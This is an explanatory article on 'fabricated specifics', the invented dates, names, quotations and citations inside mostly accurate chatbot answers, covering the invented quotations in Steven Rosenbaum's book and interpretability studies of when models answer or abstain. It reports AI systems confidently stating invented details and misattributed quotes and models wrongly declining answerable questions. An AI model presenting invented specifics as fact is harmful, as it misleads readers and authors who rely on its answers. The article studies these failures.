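# Fabricated specifics in otherwise accurate AI answers

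## What a fabricated specific is

A fabricated specific is a made-up detail, such as a date, name, number, title or quotation, in an answer that is otherwise largely correct. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce them. Researchers usually classify them as "hallucinations", a much broader term that various authors apply to almost any false or unsupported output.

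An invented case shows the pattern. Ingrid Tveskog, hydrologist, never existed. Suppose that she did, and that someone asked a chatbot about her and got this:

> Ingrid Tveskog (born 12 March 1931) was a Norwegian hydrologist who studied how rivers carry sediment. She trained in Bergen, spent most of her career at the University of Oslo and wrote a widely used textbook on river deltas. "A river," she told her students, "keeps its own accounts."

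Suppose also that the records confirm her nationality, field, training and textbook, and the year 1931, but that her birthday was on 4 November, she worked for the state water authority, and she never made the remark about rivers. The day, the employer and the quotation are fabricated specifics, and nothing in the wording distinguishes them from the accurate details.

Real answers mix true and false details in the same way. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled 157 biographies by an early version of ChatGPT, phrase by phrase. One sentence gave the subject's correct birth date, March 9, 1941, but the wrong town, Ramos Mejia. A biography held about 120 labelled phrases on average, and 15% of all phrases were false. Counted by word, 36% of numbers were false, compared with 13% of people's names. Among the first six words of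 a sentence, 9% were false, compared with 36% among the last six. That model is long obsolete, but the pattern makes sense because English sentences tend to open with the subject, which the question has already supplied, and put the particulars at the end.

### Where the definition stops

A fabricated specific appears within an otherwise true account, unlike a wholly invented answer. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, for example, asked models about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born, so any description of the meeting is entirely false.

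Models also seem to handle the two situations differently. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used the same question templates to ask models about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about ones the researchers had made up. The models declined to answer more often when the item was made up, and tended to guess when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess, while an invented item leaves none. An earlier paper, *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern with invented names. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, treated 66% of the names as real when they were spliced together from parts of real animal, plant, bacteria and medicine names, compared with 19% for freshly coined names of businesses, events and products. The two sets also differ in subject, so the comparison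 is only weak evidence that models fabricate specifics more often when they have partial knowledge than when they have none.

Common misconceptions fall outside the definition too. A model that claims people use only a tenth of their brains is repeating something that people wrote. Bang and colleagues would not call this hallucination, since the output agrees with the training data. But readers can't tell from the answer alone whether a model copied an error or invented it. Ravichander and colleagues searched for the origins of errors in large public text collections. Llama-3-70B had written code that imported 29 different software packages missing from the official index, and 21 of those names appeared in the collection. When the researchers checked a handful of such names for each model, they found that some were local files in somebody's project and others belonged to discontinued packages.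 The models may well have copied names that they seemed to have invented. But when models gave the wrong college for a US senator, the correct one was often in the text. The collections were only stand-ins for the training data of most of these models, so the search could identify only likely origins. Calling a detail "made up" is therefore usually an inference.

The last related error is misreading a document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a text that dates Google's founding to 2001. If the model answers 1998, the answer is true but unfaithful to the text. The reverse happens in summaries, where a model garbles the supplied text. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements in summaries by the better models they tested, and traced 83% to mishandling of the supplied text and only 17% to a fact brought in from outside. Some cases are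 borderline. One model tested by Fan and colleagues correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. This is a misreading if the model had opened the paper, and a fabricated specific if it was working from memory.

A fabricated specific is also stated without any warning that it may be wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, similarly reserve the word "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence, and count "I am not sure, but maybe March" as expressed uncertainty. Only 35% of the papers they audited defined the word that way. A model that makes a confident error may still be able to give the right answer. When Kim and colleagues rephrased a question many times without adding hints,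 at least one rephrasing brought out the correct fact for some of these errors.

### The arithmetic of added detail

To discuss a mixed answer, we have to split it into claims, which are short statements that can each be checked on their own. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress, which makes two claims, that the flag has a chrysanthemum design and that it has a white background. The Tveskog biography splits into about nine claims, and scoring methods work through lists of this kind.

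A claim's specificity is how precisely it pins something down. "Born on 12 March 1931" is more specific than "born in the early 1930s", a coarser answer that gives less detail but can still be true and useful. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Models vary widely in how often they abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives abstention rates on SimpleQA of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for the slightly older o4-mini. In a long answer, a model can also leave the detail out, which is less noticeable.

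Specificity has a price, and probability theory fixes its direction. For any statement A and added detail B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

because the second factor can never exceed 1. A statement with an added detail can therefore never be more probable than the statement without it. Take Tveskog's birth, with invented figures for a model that has a fair idea of her generation and no information about her birthday:

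| Statement | Chance that the new detail is right, if the line above is true | Chance that the whole statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the twentieth century | | 99% |
| Born in the 1930s | 90% | 89% |
| Born in 1931 | 60% | 53% |
| Born on 12 March 1931 | 1 in 365 | about 0.15% |

The first steps toward a more specific answer lower the chance of being right only a little, while the last step removes nearly all of it. A hazy memory of the day that was right half the time would raise the last line to 27%, still about half the figure for the year alone. "Born in the twentieth century" is almost certain to be right but almost useless, so a policy of always giving the coarsest answer appeals to nobody.

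The rule only compares a statement with a less detailed version of itself, so a well-documented birthday can easily be more likely to be true than a vague remark about somebody's influence. The rule also concerns truth, not fluency. In ordinary prose, a date of some kind is by far the most likely continuation after "born on", whether or not the model has any information about which date.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for made-up names, dates and citations. They point out that in a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong. They needed many errors to train on, and their prompts asked the models for "as many specific details and examples as possible".

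Small risks of error also add up across an answer. If an answer contains ten details and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

### Why the mixture is hard to catch

An answer that is wrong throughout tends to fail the first check, but a reader who looks up Tveskog's field, nationality and textbook will find all three confirmed, and so has a decent reason to believe the rest of the biography. These facts are also the easiest to look up, which is presumably why the model got them right. Kim and colleagues write that a confident error gives the reader "no cue to check it". Students quoted in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) called hallucinations "convincing" and "specific", and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes users who believe answers because they sound right.

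Citations make this worse. Fan and colleagues checked separately whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the model's claim. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, failed the first check for 39% of claims and the second for 84%. With web search, these figures fell to 7% and 30%. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, also with search, failed the first check for 6% of claims and the second for 52%. Search mostly fixed the first problem, so a reader who only confirms that a paper exists can still miss that it doesn't support the claim. The questions were deliberately hard, and half were built on little-cited papers, so the rates don't show how often these errors occur in everyday use.

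Spot checks can also easily miss a single false claim. If an answer contains 20 claims and one is false, someone who checks five at random will miss the false one 75% of the time. Fan and colleagues sampled five claims per answer, which is sound for estimating a model's average error rate over hundreds of answers, but not for establishing that any single answer is free of errors.

The share of claims that are false can differ greatly from the share of answers that contain a false claim. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the release of GPT-5 in 2025, shows that 12.7% of the older model o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim, alongside an average of 7.7 correct ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that newer models make fewer errors, with GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates roughly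 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. A month later, the company found substantially fewer errors again in GPT-6 Astra. This progress makes spot checks less reliable for finding the remaining errors, because a small sample of an answer's claims is more likely to miss every false one when there are fewer of them.

### How a model is trained

Explanations of fabricated specifics keep returning to how developers train models, which they do in stages.

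In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Formally, it minimises the sum of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. This favours true statements only to the extent that the text is true. If a hundred pages give Tveskog's year of birth and one gives the day, the model is trained far more on the year, while thousands of other people's biographies train it on the form "born on" followed by a day, month and year.

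In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the same next-word training on example requests paired with good answers written by people or other models. The model learns to imitate these answers, including their length, tone and level of detail.

In preference training, a language model learns from people's judgements of answers instead of by imitation. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

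That last step is one form of reinforcement learning on a score. The model writes many answers, something grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a reward model, an answer key, a program that runs tests, or another language model with instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this stage as the way its reasoning models learn to work through a long internal chain of thought before they reply. The model gets better at whatever the grader measures. False details lower the score if the grader checks facts, but a grader that only rewards thoroughness may score a made-up birthday as highly as a real one.

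The later stages of training could therefore either reduce or increase fabricated specifics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* reports that OpenAI counts reinforcement learning with human feedback among its remedies for hallucination, but human raters who cannot check a date might well prefer an answer that includes one. Three questions follow. Why do models produce a false detail when they could give a less specific answer or decline to answer? How can we measure the accuracy of an answer that is mostly right? Does training encourage fluent detail over accurate vagueness? The evidence on the last question is mixed.

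## The invented quotations in the book "The Future of Truth"

On 12 May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum, an American film-maker and media entrepreneur, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. A week later The New York Times reported that AI had invented some of its quotations, and Rosenbaum has since said that 26 of them don't hold up. The case is a useful starting point because several of the people he quoted told the newspaper exactly what was wrong.

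The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa wrote the foreword to *The Future of Truth*, and the magazine Wired ran an excerpt. Schaub notes in *New Book on AI Contains Fake AI Generated Quotes* that a critic for the review magazine Kirkus had called the book "brisk" and "conversational".

### What the Times found

As Rosenbaum tells it in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), the trouble began five days after publication. Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the Times, emailed to ask for the source of one quotation, from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The newspaper went on to find more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed, scattered among many accurate ones, according to its report, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. The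 report describes five of them:

| Person quoted | What was wrong | What the person told the Times |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | The whole passage was invented | She "never said that" |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist (two quotations) | Neither appears in the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited | They also misstate her views |
| Lee McIntyre, philosopher | The first part is real, the second is not in his words | The idea fits his work, but the wording isn't his |
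| Meredith Broussard, New York University professor | The words are hers, but from a 2023 radio interview, not the book cited | It was an AI hallucination or a misattribution |

Rosenbaum admitted to "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", took full responsibility and promised corrections. The publisher, BenBella Books, did not respond to the Times, and the distributor, Simon and Schuster, declined to comment.

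The reported count has changed since. A reader comment signed with Rosenbaum's name, under Techdirt's *AI Fabricated Quotes In A Book About AI Undermining Truth*, gave four mistakes among 380 citations, though anyone could have signed it. Rosenbaum gave the figure of 26 in an essay of October 2026. A month later, in the interview notes *Steven Rosenbaum*, the podcast host Harbinger (2026) put the number at about 20 "AI-fabricated" quotes. Both 26 and 20 could be right if some of the 26 were real words with the wrong source, like Broussard's, but that is a guess. The five that the Times described are too few to show how many of the 26 were invented, altered or misattributed.

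It is also unclear how many of the book's quotations were sound. Rosenbaum mentions more than 400 citations, but many of them support facts rather than quotations, so dividing 26 by 400 would not give the share of quotations that were false.

### How AI got into the quotations

Rosenbaum disclosed in the book's acknowledgements that he used ChatGPT and Claude. He writes that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that he wrote the book himself. In his statement to the Times, he did not trace any particular quotation to either program, so we can only guess how each one arose. There are at least three possibilities.

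A chatbot may have supplied a quotation from memory, since models often answer such requests even when they lack the information. Or it may have garbled a text that Rosenbaum gave it. In *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room* (Lasica, 2026), an interview published the same day as the book, Rosenbaum complained that when he gave ChatGPT a transcript and asked for five good quotes, some of the quotes it returned weren't in the transcript. When he objected, it would apologise and ask if he wanted quotes that were actually quotes. So he knew about the problem before anyone found it in his book. A third possibility is that a program rewrote a genuine quotation while polishing the prose around it. Rosenbaum blames this for some of the errors, writing that AI "fixed" quotes during the editing.

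Polishing could explain McIntyre's quotation, which begins with his real words and then departs from them. It doesn't explain Broussard's well, because the words are right and only the source is wrong, which could be an ordinary human mistake. Swisher and Barrett completely disowned the passages attributed to them, which suggests invention more than heavy editing.

The manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and Harbinger writes that some 30 people worked on the book. According to Rosenbaum, they caught the obvious AI errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere, quotations without a source, and false DOIs (the identification numbers of academic papers). Some of the more plausible errors survived. Any review that relies on errors looking wrong will miss the convincing ones.

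Rosenbaum concludes that the old standards of proofreading and fact-checking could not cope with AI. The examples don't really support him. Anyone who looked for the Barrett and Broussard quotations in the books he cited would have failed to find them, and people were checking quotations that way long before chatbots existed. The tracked changes show that editors worked hard on the text, but not that anyone opened the sources. Rosenbaum had told the Times that if the episode served as a warning about AI-assisted research, "that is why I wrote the book". Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, was harsher, replying that an author who hasn't checked the quotes AI gave him can't claim that the result proves his point.

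### Two of the quotations up close

In a chapter on the "post-truth world", Rosenbaum quotes McIntyre as describing efforts to undermine truth as "a form of ideological supremacy", in which people use falsehood "not to misinform, but to displace truth as a societal value". The first phrase comes from McIntyre's 2018 book *Post-Truth*, where it introduces the idea that some people try to make others believe things whether or not there is good evidence for them. The second phrase is not his, and he told the Times that, to his knowledge, he had never spoken of a "societal value", although someone might fairly say that about his work "without the quotation marks".

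A reader who searches for the opening words of the quotation will find them in McIntyre's writing and may well stop checking. The false ending stays on his subject and is consistent with his opinions, so even someone who knows his work might not notice it.

Barrett's case is different because the invented quotation gets her theory wrong. Her book *How Emotions Are Made* argues that the brain constructs emotions. Rosenbaum has her write: "Emotions aren't just reactions to truth -- they're how we construct truth." The sentence borrows her central idea of construction and sounds right to anyone who knows roughly what she thinks. But "aren't just reactions" implies that emotions are partly reactions, and Barrett told the Times that they are not reactions at all. She also tends to avoid the word "truth", which she considers a complicated concept in science.

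The passage then turns to young people who say that something "feels true". Rosenbaum's chapter was about how social media and fabricated videos affect teenagers. A psychologist's general book about emotion seemed to contain a remark on exactly that topic, and a quotation that fits an argument so closely is worth checking.

The invented parts of the Swisher, Barrett and McIntyre quotations also share the sentence pattern "not X but Y". Swisher supposedly said that a language model is not bound by Asimov's laws (the science-fiction writer's rules for robots) but by its training data and its creators' objectives. Masnick noticed the same pattern in the Wired excerpt. He warned that it isn't proof of AI writing, because models learned it from people, who also use it a lot.

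People altered quotations long before AI. The Hannah Arendt Center's *On Fake Hannah Arendt Quotations* discusses a viral misquotation that was simpler and clearer than the philosopher's own long, wandering sentences. A false quotation can be more quotable than the real one, which gives an author a reason to prefer it.

### Why the exact words matter

Most facts can be worded in many ways, so a model that has only the gist can still state them correctly, but a quotation must match the speaker's exact words. Even a faithful paraphrase becomes false inside quotation marks, because readers take the marks to mean that the speaker used those words. A writer who is unsure of the wording can easily drop the marks and report the idea.

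Pretraining makes this kind of error likely. A famous line appears on thousands of pages in the training data, so a model may learn it word for word. An ordinary sentence from a psychology book may appear only a few times, but the data contains plenty of other text by and about the author, from which the model can learn her subjects, opinions and manner. That is enough for it to produce a fluent sentence that she might have written. If the model has only partly learned her actual sentence, there are many points where several words would fit the sense equally well, but she used only one of them.

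Even a small chance of error on each word can make a long quotation unlikely to be exact. Suppose a model is recalling a real 50-word passage, about the length of the one Rosenbaum credited to Swisher, and has a 98% chance of getting each word right if it has made no mistake so far. The chance that it gets the whole passage right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The other 64% of the time, the result may still be fluent, because the model continues from whatever it has already written.

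Steve Fuller, a scholar of post-truth whom Rosenbaum interviewed for the book, does not think this matters much. MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026) reports his view that AI's mixing of quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth". McIntyre's quotation best supports this view, since he accepts the idea in it. Barrett's is a good counterexample, because the mixing produced a claim that she rejects. Even McIntyre's is misleading about his wording. Readers use quotations as evidence of how someone put a point, and may criticise or praise him for a phrase he never chose.

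### Checking a quotation by exact match

A quotation must match its source word for word, which makes it hard for a model to get right but easy to check. A checker opens the cited source and searches for the quoted words as one string, ignoring differences in capitals, line breaks and the style of dashes and quotation marks. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the checker searches for each piece separately and confirms that the pieces appear in the right order. The checker then confirms that the words are the named speaker's own and not those of someone the speaker is quoting. A simple program can do the search, whereas checking most other claims requires judging whether the source means the same thing.

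The Times's examples show where searching for a quotation can go wrong. A search finds neither of the Barrett quotations. McIntyre's turns up if the checker searches only for the opening phrase, so it is important to search for all of it. Broussard's might well turn up in a search of the whole web, so the checker has to search the cited book to find the error. Failing to find Swisher's in one article or book would not prove that she never said it, and the surest check was to ask her. Rosenbaum did this for his revised edition, after paying for a page-by-page correction of the book. He writes that he now quotes her correctly and confirmed it with her by text message.

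Harbinger similarly advises opening every link that an AI supplies and confirming that the exact quoted words are on the page. Exact matching raises some false alarms, since a scanned book may contain misread letters and two translations of the same speech will differ. A match shows only that the words are real, and a writer can still quote them out of context.

### False quotations in the news

The New York Times, which accused Rosenbaum, has made a similar mistake. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of mishaps kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that the newspaper printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Such a summary may be acceptable as a summary, but the quotation was false because Poilievre had not said those words.

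Some outlets even quote people who don't exist. In a June 2026 post in Techdirt's *hallucinations* archive, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, named five fictitious EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. Calling the organisation is a quicker way to check such quotations than searching for their wording.

*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, a BBC study from February 2025, measured how common false quotations are. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and BBC journalists reviewed the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were either altered or missing from the article cited. The assistants could search the web, so many of these errors may have come from mishandling available text rather than from faulty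 memory.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% and serious sourcing problems in 31%. These figures cover much more than quotations, so they can't show whether the 13% had risen or fallen. Both studies tested systems that are now well out of date, and neither gives a rate for assistants in late 2026.

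### Quotations with a link to their source

Some systems make false quotations easier to catch by linking each quotation to its source. Reddit Answers, an AI search feature on the discussion site Reddit, finds posts and comments on a question and writes an answer from them. The answer combines narration with quotations from users, each linked to the comment it came from. Readers can follow a link to check the wording in seconds, though the link doesn't guarantee that the quotation is exact.

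In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to the system three times each and compared the 30,000 answers with the 14.68 million comments behind them. First-person singular language ("I", "my") was much less common in the answers than in the comments, and it was harder to tell when a claim came from personal experience.

This finding concerns wording and does not measure what share of the claims in the prose the comments support. But the change in wording can affect whether a claim is supported. Suppose a user writes, "I felt dizzy for a week on this drug", and the answer says the drug causes dizziness. The comment is evidence about one person, who may have been dizzy for some other reason, but the answer presents it as a general fact.

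Goyal and colleagues also cite *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, in which Liu and colleagues directly measured how well cited sources supported the answers of four AI search engines from 2023. They found that the sources fully supported only about half of the sentences, and that about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentences. Those systems are long obsolete, but Fan and colleagues found the same kind of gap in much newer models.

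Accurate quotations can also give an unbalanced picture of a discussion. Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, and was more likely to pick formal, directive language than accounts of personal experience. Asking the same question again often produced a different answer, mainly because the system had retrieved different posts. Checking that quotations match their sources exactly would not detect these problems, since every quotation could be accurate.

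## Why Claude named a paper that its supposed author did not write

We can only guess where Rosenbaum's false quotations came from, but researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, were able to look inside a model that made a simpler error. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the most famous papers in the field, which Karpathy did not help write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, the model did not name a paper and responded that it had no reliable information about his papers.

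So the model did worse on the person it had more information about. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the error to how the model recognises names.

Lindsey and colleagues looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that tend to appear with one kind of content, such as Texas or the symptoms of a disease. To find them, they trained a second, more readable network with 30 million features to imitate part of Claude's processing. For each prompt, they diagrammed how the active features strengthened or inhibited one another. Because the diagram describes the imitation rather than Claude, they then changed the same features in Claude and checked whether its answers changed as predicted. They write that the diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published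 examples from these successes. The Karpathy case is therefore decent evidence that this kind of error happens, but not of how often it happens.

### Refusal as the default

When the researchers gave the model only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, it continued with "pickleball". The name was unfamiliar, but pretraining favours a plausible guess, and a sport nearly always follows those words. In the chat format, the same model apologised and declined to name a sport.

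The diagram for that refusal shows two groups of features with opposite effects. The word "sport" activates features that favour naming a sport. Lindsey and colleagues call the other group "can't answer", because it is active when the assistant questions a request or says it lacks information. The chat format seems to activate this group whatever the question is, so refusal is the model's default. The words "Michael Batkin" activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group further.

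Michael Jordan's name has the opposite effect. It activates features specific to the basketball player, which activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, and these inhibit the "can't answer" group. The features for naming a sport then determine the model's answer, "Basketball".

A model that works this way doesn't have to detect that a fact is missing. It declines to answer unless it recognizes something in the question, which is fine as long as it also knows the facts people ask about the names it recognizes.

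### Changing the features by hand

To test this account, the researchers artificially strengthened or suppressed groups of features and looked at the new answers:

| Question | Normal answer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
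| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| Name one paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
| Name one paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the altered model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

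Four of the five results fit the account, but the third does not, because the researchers turned up a feature that should drive refusals and got no refusal. They also needed very large changes, compared with the features' normal activity, to get interesting effects. Pushing a feature far outside its usual range shows that it can affect the answer, but is weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary use. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

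### Karpathy's name was familiar enough

None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active in the Batson prompt. Several were active in the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly than in the Jordan prompt, and they inhibited the refusal in what Anthropic calls a "misfire".

Once the model no longer refuses, it has to produce a title. It had linked Karpathy with deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks, and it picked a very well-known deep learning paper. The paper is in the right field, but Karpathy did not write it. Because the title is real, the error resembles Broussard's quotation in Rosenbaum's book, which gave the wrong source for genuine words.

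According to Anthropic's summary, misfires happen when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That doesn't quite fit the summary's own example, since the model did have information about Karpathy's field, which made its guess plausible. Partial knowledge seems to have both switched off the refusal and made the false answer more convincing. Lindsey and colleagues also assume that the model had no correct title to give. It may have had one, because Kim and colleagues found that rephrasing a question sometimes gets a correct answer from a model that first got it wrong.

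### The earlier finding in Gemma and Llama

Four months before Anthropic's study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) found similar name recognition in three small open models: two versions of Google's Gemma 2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classified an item as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

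They then searched for features that were active on the last word of one kind of name but not the other. The best of these features distinguished the two kinds for all four types of item. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on the film *12 Angry Men* and another on the non-existent *20 Angry Men*. The second was also active on "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

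These features affected refusals too. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items, and in one example it declined a question about a famous basketball player. A similar experiment with Michael Jordan failed in Claude. The two models may work differently, or Lindsey and colleagues may have missed some of the relevant features. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama, so the clearest results come from the smallest model. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

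Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet the same features influenced refusals in the chat version. So the model probably learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones in pretraining, then learned in later training to use that ability to decide when to decline.

Recognition also affected how the model looked up facts. Some parts of the model fetch information about a name and carry it to where the answer begins, and these parts attended more to familiar names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even for well-known names.

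The researchers counted an item as known if the model got two facts about it right, even if it got a third wrong. This matters for the Karpathy error because a feature that tracks this kind of familiarity is good evidence that the model has some information about a person, but not that it has a particular date or title.

### Measuring the choice to answer

Anthropic's account is based on a few prompts in one model. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the choice between answering and abstaining on 3,000 questions in ten open models from five families. The models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

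Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a raw score, or logit. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They defined the commit-abstain margin for a question x as

Δ(x) = z_c\*(x) − z_a\*(x),

where z_c\* is the highest logit among the answering tokens and z_a\* is the highest among the abstaining ones. A margin of zero or more means that the model prefers to answer, and a negative margin means that it prefers to abstain. Because of the way logits translate into probabilities, the best answering token is e^Δ times as likely as the best abstaining one. For one unanswerable question the margin was 3.25, which makes the answering token about 26 times as likely.

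The sign of the margin at the first token matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The questions came from three benchmarks that each mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions have no established answer, for instance because they concern unsolved problems or future events. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. In MuSiQue, they require several steps to answer, and one of the necessary documents is missing.

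To find out whether the margin reflected this difference, the researchers calculated its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. A useless measure scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The mean across the ten models and three benchmarks was 0.811, with individual results from 0.640 to 0.913, so the models were usually less inclined to answer when no answer was available.

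Even so, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure "of control rather than of knowledge" because the models contained information about which questions were unanswerable but didn't reliably use it.

The 27% includes answers that fabricate nothing, as two of the paper's case studies show, so it is not a rate of fabrication. In one, the passage describes a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question is whose key figures returned to parliament. The model's answer, that Labour's did not return, counts as unsupported although it sensibly corrects the question. In the other, the question is whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The model's answer, that they could,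 may be too confident, but it contains no made-up detail.

### Early pushes and late corrections

A model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total that eventually determines the logits. This makes it possible to split the margin into a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Each v is the contribution of one component, and κ stands for a few leftover terms. The components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP sublayers, which process the information at each position. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining.

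On average, contributions in favour of answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up answering or abstaining. When it abstained on an unanswerable question, the total then fell sharply. When it wrongly answered one, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to change the outcome.

This looks different from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal comes first and familiarity removes it. The models may differ, or "can't answer" features may be active early in a model but affect its choice of words only in the last layers. In that case, both descriptions could hold for the same model.

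Nguyen and colleagues next looked for the components that matter most. They attached an adjustable gate to each of the more promising ones and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed all the gates to open, and in another to close. The components whose gates resisted this push formed what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components. They labelled some of these "commitment-promoting" and others "abstention-promoting", and the commitment-promoting ones tended to be in earlier layers.

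Those labels are not fully reliable. Removing the commitment-promoting components should have made the models abstain more, but 31.7% of test questions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by saying that the components separate answerable from unanswerable questions, which fits the average AUROC drop of 0.17 without them. The labelling rule may also be partly responsible, because it depends on how a component's contribution differs between the two kinds of question. A component that had no effect on answerable questions and strongly promoted abstention on unanswerable ones would still be labelled commitment-promoting.

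Strengthening the components had effects that better matched their names. Up to a factor of three, boosting the commitment-promoting components made the models answer more, and boosting the abstention-promoting ones made them abstain more. At a factor of 1,000, boosting the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but when the abstention-promoting ones were boosted that much, unsupported answers returned to roughly their original rate in most of the models. So the evidence that corrections come late and are often too weak is fairly good, but it is doubtful that the components divide neatly into two opposing groups.

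### What a small added policy gained

If the components carry information that the final margin loses, a separate program should be able to use it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they call a policy, to read the circuit's contributions and decide whether the model should answer. The policy decided correctly on 81.4% of test questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own margin. A policy that read the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin. On two benchmarks that the policy had not trained on, the gain averaged 6.9 points.

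Most of the improvement came from questions that the models had wrongly declined to answer. The share of answerable questions on which they abstained fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Half the test questions were unanswerable, so the published figures imply that unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%. A policy like this would make a model more useful but prevent only a minority of its unsupported answers.

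### Some questions invite invented answers more than others

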